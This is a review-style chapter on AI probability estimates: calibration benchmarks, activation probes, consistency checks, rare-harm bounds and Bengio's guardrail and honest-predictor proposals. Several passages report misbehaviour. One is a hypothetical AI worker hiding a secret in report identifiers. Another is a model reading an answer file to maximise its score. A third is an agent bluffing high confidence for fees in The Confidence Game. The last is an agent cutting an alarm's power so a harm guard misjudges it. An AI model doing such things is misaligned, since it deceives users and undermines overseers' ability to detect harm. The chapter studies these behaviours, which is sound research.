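Nobody can look up the correct probability of a single real event, so Dai, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *ProbabilityBench*, invented three small worlds in which they can calculate the correct probability of a single case.

In one of these worlds, an AI worker may be leaking a secret letter to other AI systems. It files reports under a random 16-letter identifier, and half the time it writes the secret letter into the identifier, at a position that depends on the type of report. An auditor knows only that the secret is one of, say, four letters. If the worker is leaking, the letter at that position must be one of the four. If it isn't, the chance is 4/26. So when the letter is one of the four, the probability of a leak is 1/(1 + 4/26), or 0.867, and otherwise it is zero. In the other worlds, a model predicts whether a journal will accept a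 paper or a company will default. The outcome depends on a random adjustment and eight factors, some of them hidden. The researchers add up the probabilities of all the hidden states that fit the visible facts.

The models read a short memo on each case. They don't see the rule, but they see examples of other memos with their outcomes. The score is the relative entropy between the true and stated probabilities, the measure used earlier for a Bayesian learner's errors. It doesn't use the outcomes of the tested cases, so sampling noise in those outcomes can't affect it.

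Dai and colleagues compared 16 models on 900 cases per world, with 25 examples each. Half were ordinary language models and half were "decision models", which return a probability directly and cost less. GPT-5.6 Terra had the lowest error on the papers, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 on the leaks and the defaults.

In a closer comparison, more examples did not always help. The table shows the mean error in nats on the papers, over 1,500 cases, for a decision model called Jev and for GPT-5.6 Luna. The last row shows the error from giving every paper the overall acceptance rate of 24 per cent, and it can be calculated from the published properties of that world.

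| Forecaster | No examples | 50 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Jev | 0.248 | 0.203 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.199 | 0.411 |
| Always 24 per cent | 0.358 | 0.358 |

A forecaster who gave a fair coin a 79 per cent chance of heads would have an error of 0.20 nats. With 50 examples, Luna did worse than someone who ignored the memos, although its results varied a lot between worlds and between samples. The forecaster in the last row is perfectly calibrated, so a calibration test alone would have ranked it above both models.

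Good decisions don't guarantee good probabilities either. In another experiment, Luna studied 50 memos and wrote a program to make the predictions. In one run on the leaks, where the instructions called for accuracy and the exact secret letter was visible, the program found the hidden rule and its decisions were as accurate as possible. But it gave a probability of 1 whenever the letters matched, and the correct probability is 26/27, or about 0.963.

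Exact probabilities can also expose cheating. In some runs, the researchers gave Luna a file of the test answers and told it to maximise its test score. One program for predicting the defaults looked up the answers and was right on all 500 cases. Measured against the true probabilities, its decisions had an expected accuracy of 96.1 per cent, below the 97.5 per cent maximum achievable from the memos. Without the file, its recorded accuracy fell to 83.8 per cent.

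ProbabilityBench meets all three conditions better than any test on real events can. But the researchers chose every factor and weight and wrote the memos from fixed templates, so a model that does well may still forecast real defaults badly. A model with a high error may have failed to learn the rule, or it may have learned the rule and reported it poorly.

### Confidence in the model's own answers

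In many tests, researchers ask a model a question and then ask how likely its answer is to be right. This work began with classifiers. A 2017 paper by Guo and colleagues on neural networks helped make expected calibration error (ECE) the usual measure. In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues reported that language models "mostly" know what they know.

Training on instructions and human ratings seems to damage language models' calibration, even when it improves their accuracy. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense summarise evidence for this, and evidence that models are reasonably calibrated on multiple-choice questions after their initial training. One reason may be that benchmarks reward guessing. A guess with a 20 per cent chance of being right earns 0.2 marks on average, while "I don't know" earns none. Models are also more confident in an answer when it appears as their own output than when a user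 supplies it. The paper is a position paper without new experiments, so the strength of these claims depends on the earlier studies. It also points out that "correct" and "confidence" have no agreed definitions in open-ended writing.

*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* ran Eternis-Forecaster 8B ten times on each of 296 questions at each of ten temperature settings, which control how much randomness goes into the choice of words. Over most of that range, the model was right about 37 per cent of the time but stated a confidence of about 50 per cent. As the temperature rose from 0.2 to 2.0, the share of runs that agreed on the most common answer fell from 66 to 30 per cent, but the stated confidence hardly moved. The prompts also explained that the model would be scored by a version of the Brier rule, so describing a proper score to a model is evidently not enough to make it calibrated.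 Because the 29,600 runs share only 296 outcomes, they are weaker evidence than the same number of forecasts on separate questions would be.

### Training for better probabilities

Training that rewards only correct answers gives a confident wrong answer the same reward as a tentative one. Some newer methods add a reward based on the Brier score, and others train the model's statement of confidence separately from its reasoning.

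Another approach corrects a model's forecasts without changing the model. Dai, Teehan and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty*, trained a small language model to read a question and a larger model's forecast, then return a better forecast. They trained it on human forecasts as well as outcomes, because one outcome per question can't show how uncertain the probability itself is. Two forecasters who both put the chance at 60 per cent get the same score on every outcome, even if one means give or take 7 points and the other give or take 20. The spread of opinion among human forecasters supplies some of this missing information.

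The researchers used 11,355 questions from Metaculus and Polymarket. The 1,614 test questions all resolved between August 2025 and January 2026, after every tested model's training data ended. This guards against memorised answers, though a question with a deadline after January 2026 could enter the set only by resolving early. The corrected forecasts were generally better calibrated and more accurate than those from standard corrections such as Platt scaling, and also better than those of models fine-tuned for forecasting. The gain carried over to questions from Kalshi, which were not used in training. This is encouraging, but Kalshi is another prediction market, so its questions were not a big departure from the training set. The researchers also left out sport, weather and cryptocurrency, so the result provides little evidence about those subjects.

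*Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues, 2026) uses "calibration" in a different sense. If a user asks a model many times for a random number from 1 to 10, each number should come up about a tenth of the time, but usually some come up far too often. The researchers trained 12 models to draw numbers from 24 families of distributions and tested them on 12 other families, with 1,000 draws per prompt. The typical error fell by a factor of two to four.

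This gain extended to quite different tasks. The trained models gave more varied answers to requests such as "name a random city", and most did better on a benchmark of novelty, though some got worse at arithmetic. The experiment is a sound test of sampling, because the researchers knew the target distributions and kept the test families out of the training. But it doesn't test whether models estimate probabilities correctly. A model that can perfectly imitate a coin that lands heads 70 per cent of the time may still be wrong to say that the chance of rain is 70 per cent.

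### Stated numbers and internal signals

The probe described at the start, which predicts from a model's internal activations whether its answer is right, was better calibrated than the stated probabilities of Eternis-Forecaster 8B. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* repeats the comparison on two general-purpose models, GLM-4.7-Flash and GLM-4.5-Air. The researchers left the models unchanged and trained each probe on 11,835 runs, three for each of 3,945 questions, then tested it on 2,960 runs covering 296 other questions. The table also includes tests on new sources of questions and on competition mathematics. For the mathematics, the researchers compared the probe with the best other measure of confidence after recalibration.

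| Model and questions | Rival measure | ECE of rival | ECE of probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7-Flash, forecasting | Stated | 0.287 | 0.054 |
| GLM-4.5-Air, forecasting | Stated | 0.255 | 0.102 |
| Eternis-Forecaster 8B, sports news | Stated | 0.089 | 0.064 |
| Eternis-Forecaster 8B, Al Jazeera news | Stated | 0.178 | 0.140 |
| Qwen3-8B, mathematics | Token probabilities, recalibrated | 0.270 | 0.083 |
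| Qwen3-8B trained for calibration, mathematics | Stated, recalibrated | 0.125 | 0.143 |

The gaps for the two GLM models are far too large to be due to chance, even if we count only the 296 questions. But the first four comparisons are not quite fair, because the researchers fitted the probe to thousands of right and wrong answers and left the stated numbers uncorrected. Relabelling might have repaired much of the error in the stated numbers, as in the ten-forecast example. In the last row, where the stated numbers did get such a correction, they did slightly better than the probe.

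Relabelling can't explain everything, though, because it leaves the order of the forecasts unchanged and so can't improve the AUC (here, the chance that a right answer gets a higher number than a wrong one). For GLM-4.5-Air, the AUC was 0.691 for the stated numbers and 0.783 for the probe. In some runs, the model's reasoning had already revealed a probability that the probe could read. With those runs removed, the probe's lead in AUC was 0.110 (95 per cent interval 0.069 to 0.149). For GLM-4.7-Flash, the corresponding check left only 423 runs and a lead of 0.055, with an interval that includes zero.

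The study kept its test questions separate from the training questions, and its intervals account for repeated runs. The forecasting questions are about past events, so the risks of backtesting apply. Both companies behind the study have an interest in the result, since Eternis makes the forecasting model and Goodfire's research software ran the experiments.

### What a probe can show about honesty

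The paper concludes that overconfidence is "less a failure of self-knowledge than of self-report", which goes further than the measurements support. A probe shows that someone with an answer key can learn to predict the model's mistakes from its activations. To call the model dishonest, one would also have to show that it uses this information as its own estimate and then states a different one.

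A simpler explanation is that the probe picks out difficult questions. It must be doing this when it reads the activations before the model has written any reasoning, because they are then the same for every run on a question. Its AUC at that point is already about 0.76, as high as at the end. A separate program might be able to pick out difficult questions from the text alone. The small corrector built by Dai, Teehan and colleagues sees only the question and the stated forecast, and it also improves calibration. Probes trained on shuffled answers fail, which rules out some artefacts but not this explanation.

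Another experiment tests whether the written reasoning shows which evidence affected the stated probability. The researchers removed one news article at a time from the prompts and compared the results with the originals. In 460 of 1,303 cases, the stated probability moved by more than five percentage points. In 107 of those 460, the reasoning changed no more than it normally does between runs, so a reader could not have told from it that the article mattered. The probe's output still moved in the same direction as the stated probability in 78.5 per cent of the 107. When the researchers inserted a false article instead, the model nearly always mentioned it, and it adopted the false evidence without saying so on only 12 of 489 questions.

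The paper calls the probe a "lie detector" based on this evidence. The probe is a useful check on the reasoning, which leaves out some of what affects the forecast. But in these cases the stated number did change in response to the missing article, and the probe mostly matched that number, so the cases don't show a model hiding its real estimate behind a false one.

The reasoning may have little effect on the confidence the model states. When the researchers made a larger version of the model answer without reasoning first, it gave the answer it most often reached after reasoning on 67 per cent of the test questions. Its average confidence on each question was also almost the same (a rank correlation of 0.90). Reasoning raised accuracy by only 1.9 percentage points.

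### The Confidence Game

A more direct test of honesty is to tell the model the correct probability and see what it reports. *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) does this in a setting where the model gains from exaggerating.

A user has a series of tasks. She can do each one herself, which always works but takes effort, or pay a smaller fee to an AI agent, which may fail. The agent knows whether its chance of success on the task is high or low, and it reports one or the other before the user decides whether to delegate. It gets its fee whenever she delegates, even if it fails, so only its reputation deters it from lying. The user doesn't know whether the agent is honest or how able it is, and she can learn this only from the tasks she delegates.

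Arghal and colleagues prove that in a game of two rounds, honest reporting can't be an equilibrium if the reports affect anyone's payoff. If the user expected honesty, she would attribute any failure after a confident report to bad luck, so the agent could gain from a false report without harming its reputation. An agent does best to always claim high confidence if its reputation is strong enough that the user would still trust it after a failure. If one failure would end her trust, an agent that cares enough about the next fee does best to falsely claim high confidence on only some of the hard tasks.

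They then put a language model in the agent's place and told the model its true chance of success. Across 100 situations, they varied the user's opinion of the agent and how much the present fee mattered relative to the next one. The model claimed high confidence on 98 per cent of the easy tasks and on 56 per cent of the tasks it would probably fail, a figure that rose to 90 per cent in the situation where it bluffed most.

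The incentive explains only part of this. In 36 of the 100 situations, the user distrusted the agent so much that no report could change the payoffs. Yet the model reported high confidence on at least half of the hard tasks in 75 situations, including at least 11 of those 36. It may have misjudged the user, as it did elsewhere. Where she was certain to delegate after a confident report, the model put the chance that she would at 68 per cent on average. It chose the report with the higher payoff, by its own estimates, 95 per cent of the time. Where an agent should in theory always bluff, the model bluffed on only 72 per cent of hard tasks.

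A confident report from an honest agent means that the task is easy. If half of all tasks are easy and the agent bluffs at the measured rates, only 64 per cent of confident reports come from easy tasks, and the reports don't show which ones. Arghal and colleagues calculate that a user who takes these reports at face value loses 68 per cent of what she would have gained from an honest agent. If she knew the bluffing rates, she could recover less than a third of that loss.

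In a second experiment, the model answered real multiple-choice questions in mathematics and had to judge its own chances. The researchers first asked for its confidence outside the game, which averaged 82 per cent, while 73 per cent of its answers were right. Inside the game, the gap between confidence and accuracy grew from about 10 percentage points to 19. Confidence also became a poorer guide to which answers were right. When the model reported 90 per cent or more, it was right 87 per cent of the time outside the game and 74 per cent inside it.

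Both experiments have strong designs for testing reporting. In the first, the researchers supplied the correct probability, so ignorance can't explain the false reports. The second compares the same model with and without the incentive. If some of the questions were in the model's training data, that would affect its accuracy in both conditions.

The implications for systems in use are much less clear. The researchers gave the model a role in which bluffing is profitable, so a model that bluffs may be playing the game as described. The user was a formula that applied Bayes' rule, and real users may react differently. Few deployed systems have a prompt that promises a fee for each task. Arghal and colleagues suggest that training on human approval or for user engagement could unintentionally create a similar incentive, but they didn't test this.

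The results show that a model's calibration on neutral questions may not hold once the model has something to gain from the user's trust. A company that plans to let an agent bid for work by stating its confidence should therefore test the agent with the same prompt and payments it will have in use.

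## Probabilities of events too rare or too distant to check

Suppose a developer wants to show that an AI agent causes a serious accident on fewer than 1 in 10,000 tasks. If the true probability were exactly 1 in 10,000, the chance of seeing no accident in *n* independent tasks would be 0.9999ⁿ, which falls to 5 per cent when *n* is about 30,000. So the developer needs about 30,000 tasks without an accident to claim, at 95 per cent confidence, that the probability is lower. In general, *n* independent cases without an event give an upper limit of about 3/*n* on its probability at the same confidence, so a limit of one in a million requires about three million cases.

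A developer who decides in advance to allow one accident needs about 47,000 tasks, and one who decides to allow two needs about 63,000. A safe agent can easily fail the stricter test, which allows no accidents in 30,000 tasks. If its true probability of an accident is 1 in 20,000 per task, half the limit, it still has a 78 per cent chance of at least one accident during the test.

The tasks must also be independent and resemble those the agent will meet in use. If 30,000 tasks are variations on a few hundred scenarios, they may give only as much evidence as a far smaller number of independent tasks. The result can also go out of date as the agent or its tasks change. For an event that could happen only once, decades from now, there is no sample to test.

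### Why good calibration on common events does not carry over

A system's good record on ordinary probabilities doesn't show that its tiny ones are accurate. Suppose a system is perfectly calibrated between 5 and 95 per cent, but events it calls one in a million happen one time in a thousand. If 1,000 of its 10,000 forecasts are of this kind, the checker can expect to see one of these events happen, and has a 37 per cent chance of seeing none. The error adds about one ten-millionth to the Brier score and only 0.0001 to the true expected calibration error, while chance alone typically produces a calibration error of about 0.01 in a record of that size.

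A sceptic who bets as if the probability were 1 in 1,000 needs only one event, because that event multiplies the sceptic's capital by about 1,000. But the sceptic has to wait for about 700 of these forecasts to have an even chance of seeing one.

Recalibrating on common events doesn't solve the problem either. In the mortgage study, Xu described miscalibration by a slope that multiplies the stated log-odds. With a slope of 0.8, events given a probability of 70 per cent happen 66 per cent of the time. Detecting that error takes nearly 1,000 forecasts of 70 per cent. With the same slope, events given a probability of 1 in a million happen 1 time in 63,000, which is 16 times as often as stated. A slope fitted to common events also may not hold for rare ones.

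### A bound from the most alarming plausible theory

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to bound the probability of harm without first counting accidents. A program keeps a list of theories, each of which gives probabilities for what the program will observe and for whether a proposed action will cause harm. The program gives each theory a prior weight and updates the weights by Bayes' rule. Averaging the theories' harm probabilities could badly understate the risk if the true theory has little weight so far. The program therefore looks for a more pessimistic theory that the data still support, and blocks the action if that theory's harm probability is above a set limit.

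The simplest case is independent observations from one fixed distribution. If the theories are all different and the true one has a positive prior weight, its posterior probability tends to 1. After enough observations, the theory with the largest product of posterior probability and harm probability gives a harm probability at least as high as the true theory's.

The theorem doesn't specify how many observations are enough. Suppose the true theory gives a 90 per cent chance of harm and its only rival gives 2 per cent. When the true theory's posterior is 1 per cent, its posterior times its chance of harm is 0.009. The same product for the rival is 0.0198, so the program picks the rival and reports a 2 per cent chance of harm. It switches to the true theory only when that theory's posterior passes about 2.2 per cent.

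An agent that chooses its own actions doesn't produce independent data, and the guarantee is then weaker. Let *w* be the prior weight of the true theory. The posterior of the true theory is *w* divided by the capital of a sceptic who starts with one unit and bets against that theory, using the weighted average of all the theories' predictions. Since the theory is true, Ville's inequality says that this capital has a probability of at most δ of ever reaching 1/δ. So with probability at least 1 − δ, the posterior of the true theory never falls below δ*w*. (A positive *w* is the grain of truth that also limited a learner's total error to ln(1/*w*).)

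The program can use this to choose a list of theories. It ranks them by posterior probability and keeps each theory whose posterior is at least a fraction α of the sum of its own posterior and those of all theories ranked above it. If α is below δ*w*, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true theory is on the list at every step. Whenever it is, the highest probability of harm that any listed theory assigns to an action the agent considers is an upper bound on the true probability.

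The difficulty is that α has to be very small. If *w* is 2⁻²⁰ (about one in a million) and δ is 0.01, then α must be below 0.01 × 2⁻²⁰, or about 9.5 × 10⁻⁹. The program must therefore keep a theory with a posterior of one in 100 million. If opening a particular valve is sure to cause a disaster under that theory, the bound is 100 per cent.

A false theory drops off the list only if it predicts the data badly. For example, a rival that starts with the same weight as the true theory, but gives a 50 per cent chance to events that happen 60 per cent of the time, drops off after about 920 observations. But a rival that agrees with the true theory about everything observed so far, and differs only in predicting that an action nobody has tried will cause disaster, loses no weight. If every extra bit in a theory's description halves its prior, this rival stays on the list unless its description is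 at least 27 bits (a little over three characters of plain text) longer than the true theory's.

A prior of 2⁻²⁰ is also high for a complete theory of the world. With a prior of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, α would have to be about 10⁻³⁰³, and almost any alarming theory would stay on the list. Nobody knows *w*, so the developer has to guess it, and the guarantee fails if the guess is too high.

### The exploding bandit

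Bengio and colleagues tried the method on an artificial gambling problem. The agent has ten slot-machine arms to choose from, each described by ten features that are either present or absent. An arm's average reward is the number of its features that are on a hidden list. Individual rewards vary around this average with a standard deviation of 1. If a reward goes above a set level, the machine explodes and the episode ends. The agent favours high rewards, so it tends to choose the dangerous arms.

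Each episode lasted at most 25 steps, and the results are averages over 10,000 episodes. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible hidden lists, all equally likely at the start, so a guarantee with δ = 0.01 requires an α below about 10⁻⁵.

With α near 0, the guard rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions and little reward. With α near 1, it rejected few actions and explosions were frequent. At values in between, it did about as well as a guard that averaged the theories' harm probabilities, sometimes slightly better and sometimes slightly worse. The guard designed for independent data was also very cautious, though its assumptions did not hold here.

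When α was large, the guard usually underestimated the danger of actions with a true harm probability of 50 per cent, even though it overestimated harm more often than not across all actions. A high overall rate of overestimates is therefore little reassurance if it comes mostly from the safe actions.

Even a guard that knew the hidden list allowed many explosions when its limit was 10 per cent per action, because 25 actions at that limit give a 93 per cent chance of at least one explosion. A limit of 1 in 10,000 only delays the problem, since 30,000 actions at that limit give a 95 per cent chance of causing harm at least once.

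This was an easy problem for the method because the true theory was on a short list and the program could calculate every posterior exactly. Bengio and colleagues leave open how to approximate the posterior in realistic cases, how to limit the excess caution, and how to stop an agent from learning to exploit errors in the risk estimate.

### Harm that nobody records

Suppose a factory's program learns about gas leaks only from an alarm log, and it considers two theories: that harm occurs when gas leaks, and that harm occurs when the alarm records a leak. As long as the alarm works, both theories predict the same log, so no amount of data from it will change the ratio of their posterior probabilities.

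Now the agent proposes to cut the power to the alarm and open a valve. The first theory gives a 90 per cent chance of harm and the second gives zero. If the second theory has 99 per cent of the posterior, the weighted average is 0.9 per cent, and a guard that used this average might allow the action. A guard that uses the highest plausible figure, 90 per cent, blocks it.

This protection may last only until the alarm first fails. The log then matches the second theory's predictions, and the first theory may lose so much weight that it drops off the list. Bengio and colleagues therefore aim to prevent the first act of tampering. This works only if the true theory counts tampering itself as harm.

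### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

In *The Confidence Game*, a language model exaggerated its chance of success when a confident report could earn it a fee. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a system whose reports should not depend on any such reward. The paper calls a predictor honest if it approximates the Bayesian posterior, so that only its prior, model class and data determine its answer. An honest predictor can still be wrong if it has too little data or a bad prior.

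Bengio and colleagues start with the training text, which mixes facts with people's claims. A preparation step would change "the Earth is flat" to "this source said in 2025 that the Earth is flat", but leave measurements, proofs and program outputs as plain facts. Whether the Earth is flat becomes a hidden variable that the predictor must give a probability. They expect one fact about the world to explain many people's statements, so that training rewards working out what is true rather than imitating what people say. They specify what the preparation step must achieve but do not provide an algorithm for it.

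The argument for accuracy is that the training loss is lowest exactly at the posterior. The paper assumes that, with enough computation, the predictor comes close to the posterior, in absolute difference, on nearly all the questions it will face. It would then rarely be confident where the posterior does not justify it. This conclusion depends mostly on the assumption, and a small absolute difference can still be a large error for a rare event. A predictor that is always within 0.001 of the posterior could give a probability of one in a million where the posterior gives 1 in 1,000, so rare harms would need a much closer approximation.

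The safety argument first requires that training never reward a predictor for what happens after someone uses its answers. A separate guardrail withholds an answer if the predictor estimates that releasing it would raise the log-odds of a specified harm by a set amount or more. Training could still produce a dangerous predictor by accident, so Bengio and colleagues sort all possible predictors into bands with similar training loss. If *R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band when training starts from random settings, and *C* limits how many times larger training can make that share, then the probability of having a dangerous predictor at any stage of training is at most *C* × *R*. For example, if *R* were one in a billion and *C* were 1,000, the limit would be one in a million.

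The paper argues that *R* should be tiny because serious harm would take many coordinated mistakes. In its example, a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot would have to wrongly approve 100 messages to each of 100 users for serious harm to occur. If 1 per cent of predictors make each mistake, and the mistakes are independent, the share that make all 10,000 is 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. The theorem doesn't assume independence, and the figure is only an illustration. But mistakes often share a cause, as with the twenty forecasts about one election. If a single flaw makes a predictor call every conversation safe, the share that make all 10,000 mistakes could be close to the share that have the flaw. An appendix acknowledges that the argument can fail if the harmful errors lie in directions common among predictors with similar loss.

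Bengio and colleagues also acknowledge that nobody can calculate *C* or *R* directly in practice. A search that found many dangerous predictors would refute a claim that *R* is small, but a search that found none would not prove it. By the rule of three, showing that *R* is below one in a billion would require randomly sampling three billion predictors from each band.

The theory also makes the strong assumptions that the prior gives positive weight to a correct causal model of the world, that the future follows the same causal mechanisms as the past, and that nobody chose the data to steer the predictions. The theorem measures danger by the posterior's own estimate of harm, so it doesn't count a hazard that this estimate misses. It also requires that the guardrail would be safe enough if it used the exact posterior, which isn't guaranteed, because many small permitted risks can add up. The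 paper excludes deliberate misuse, mistakes from too little data or computing power, and the interaction of several predictors.

A trained model might also represent information internally that its answers don't reveal. Researchers call the task of getting it to report this information "eliciting latent knowledge". In *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, a talk about the same programme, Bengio argues that a predictor of this kind may withhold knowledge but will not lie, so people can trust its confident answers. The 2026 paper claims only a partial solution. Even a complete solution would give people the model's best estimate, which may be a poor guide to a rare harm.

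LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), an announcement by the nonprofit that Bengio founded, presents the paper as a formal safety case. The wider programme, called Scientist AI, has drawn published criticism. *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the system would suffer the same alignment failures as AI agents, and that the method would fall short in theory and in practice. Rob Wiblin, introducing an interview with Bengio, reports critics' concerns that the approach is less technically sound in practice and may arrive too late to matter. The missing algorithm for preparing the text partly supports the practical objection.

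### Checks that need no outcomes

If a forecaster gives each of two rival candidates a 60 per cent chance of winning the same election, we know before the vote that the forecasts are inconsistent, because they add up to more than 100 per cent. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) developed ten checks of this kind. They asked models logically related questions separately and tested whether the answers obeyed the laws of probability.

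The researchers measure a contradiction by the profit that a trader could guarantee by betting against the answers. Suppose a model gives an event a probability of 0.7 and its opposite 0.5. The second answer implies a probability of 0.5 for the event, so the model is like two forecasters who disagree, and the trader can bet using a probability between theirs, as the sceptic did earlier. The guaranteed profit on this scale is about 0.043. Answers of 0.5 and 0.6 would give a profit of about 0.01, which the researchers chose as the threshold for a violation.

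This threshold is fairly lenient for rare events. If a model puts the probability of a harm at 1 in 10,000 and separately puts the chance of no harm at 99 per cent, the second answer implies a risk 100 times as high as the first. Yet the guaranteed profit is only 0.008, so the model passes.

The tests covered GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.1, o1-mini and other models of that period, on questions from forecasting websites and questions written from news articles. The table shows six of the checks. The third column gives the share of o1-mini's answers that violated each check, and the last column gives the correlation across forecasters between violations and the Brier score. In both columns, the first figure is for website questions and the second for news questions.

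| Check | Requirement | Violations by o1-mini | Correlation with Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 58% / 52% | 0.60 / −0.36 |
| Paraphrase | Two wordings get the same probability | 56% / 53% | 0.57 / 0.13 |
| Consequence | If A implies B, P(A) is at most P(B) | 27% / 18% | 0.51 / 0.21 |
| And–or | P(A) + P(B) = P(A or B) + P(A and B) | 65% / 57% | 0.20 / 0.02 |
| Conditional | P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 41% / 66% | 0.92 / 0.71 |
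| Expected evidence | P(A) is the average of its values given B and given not B, weighted by their probabilities | 47% / 45% | 0.20 / −0.11 |

Over all ten checks, the correlation with Brier scores was 0.62 for website questions and 0.49 for news questions. But the error rate on a general-knowledge test also correlated with those scores, at 0.55 and 0.38, so consistency may mostly be a sign of a generally better model. The researchers also excluded forecasters that scored worse than a constant guess of 50 per cent.

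A forecaster who always says 50 per cent passes seven of the ten checks, including five of the six in the table. Paleka and colleagues also built a program that adjusted a model's answers to remove contradictions. It made the answers more consistent on the checks it targeted, but did not reliably improve their accuracy or their consistency on other checks. To test forecasts of distant events, the researchers published 3,000 sets of questions that resolve in 2028. These can already reveal contradictions in a model's answers, but nobody can yet tell which answer is wrong.

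Newer models do better on some simple checks. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, tested seven of them on the expected-evidence rule, also called the law of total probability. In his version, the models have to infer the condition from records. In one case, a newspaper and other sources have reported on whether a textile plant will close, and the newspaper may be careful or careless. The correct probability of closure is 0.114 if the newspaper is careful and 0.374 if it is careless, and the probability that it is careful is 0.258. The overall probability of closure should therefore be 0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307. Potash asked for each of these numbers in a separate conversation.

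All seven models answered the same 1,590 prompts. For each model, the table shows the average error of its direct answers and the average contradiction between those answers and the ones implied by its other numbers. Both are in log-odds, where a difference of 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points near 50 per cent.

| Model | Contradiction | Error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.34 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.38 |
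| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.37 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.47 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.73 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.41 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.50 |

GPT-6.1 Sol was the most coherent model, but its error was still about four times its contradiction, much larger than a coherence check could reveal. Some of that error comes from cases that describe frequencies in words such as "usually", which a model may reasonably translate into a different number than Potash intended.

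Within each model, answers with larger contradictions tended to have larger errors, with correlations between 0.40 and 0.62. Some of this correlation is unavoidable, because two estimates that are far apart cannot both be close to the truth, but a large contradiction is still a useful warning of error. When Potash reworded the questions, some contradictions appeared with only some wordings, but those of Gemini, DeepSeek and Haiku partly persisted, so averaging repeated answers would not remove them. Longer reasoning did not make a model's answers to a given question more consistent.

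These results don't show how the models handle rare events, because Potash kept the correct probabilities between 10 and 90 per cent and scored any answer below 1 per cent as if it were 1 per cent.

A set of probabilities can also pass every coherence check and be wrong throughout. Suppose a plant has two safety valves, and an accident happens only if both fail on the same day. A system assumes that they fail independently, each with a daily probability of 1 in 1,000, so it gives an accident a daily probability of 1 in 1,000,000. In reality both valves depend on one power supply, each fails on 1 day in 500, and half the time the other fails with it. The actual daily probability of an accident is therefore 1 in 1,000.

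| Event | System's probability | True probability |
|---|---|---|
| The first valve fails | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| The second valve fails | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| The second fails, given that the first has failed | 0.001 | 0.5 |
| At least one fails | 0.001999 | 0.003 |
| Both fail | 0.000001 | 0.001 |

Every number in the system's column is wrong, but the numbers are consistent with one another, so no trader could guarantee a profit by betting at those odds. The true probability of an accident is 1,000 times the system's figure. Correcting each valve's failure rate but still assuming that the valves fail independently would raise that figure only to four in a million. An engineer could find the larger error, the assumption of independence, by checking how often the second valve was also out of action when the first one failed. Switching off the first valve by hand would not reveal it, because the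 power supply would still be on.
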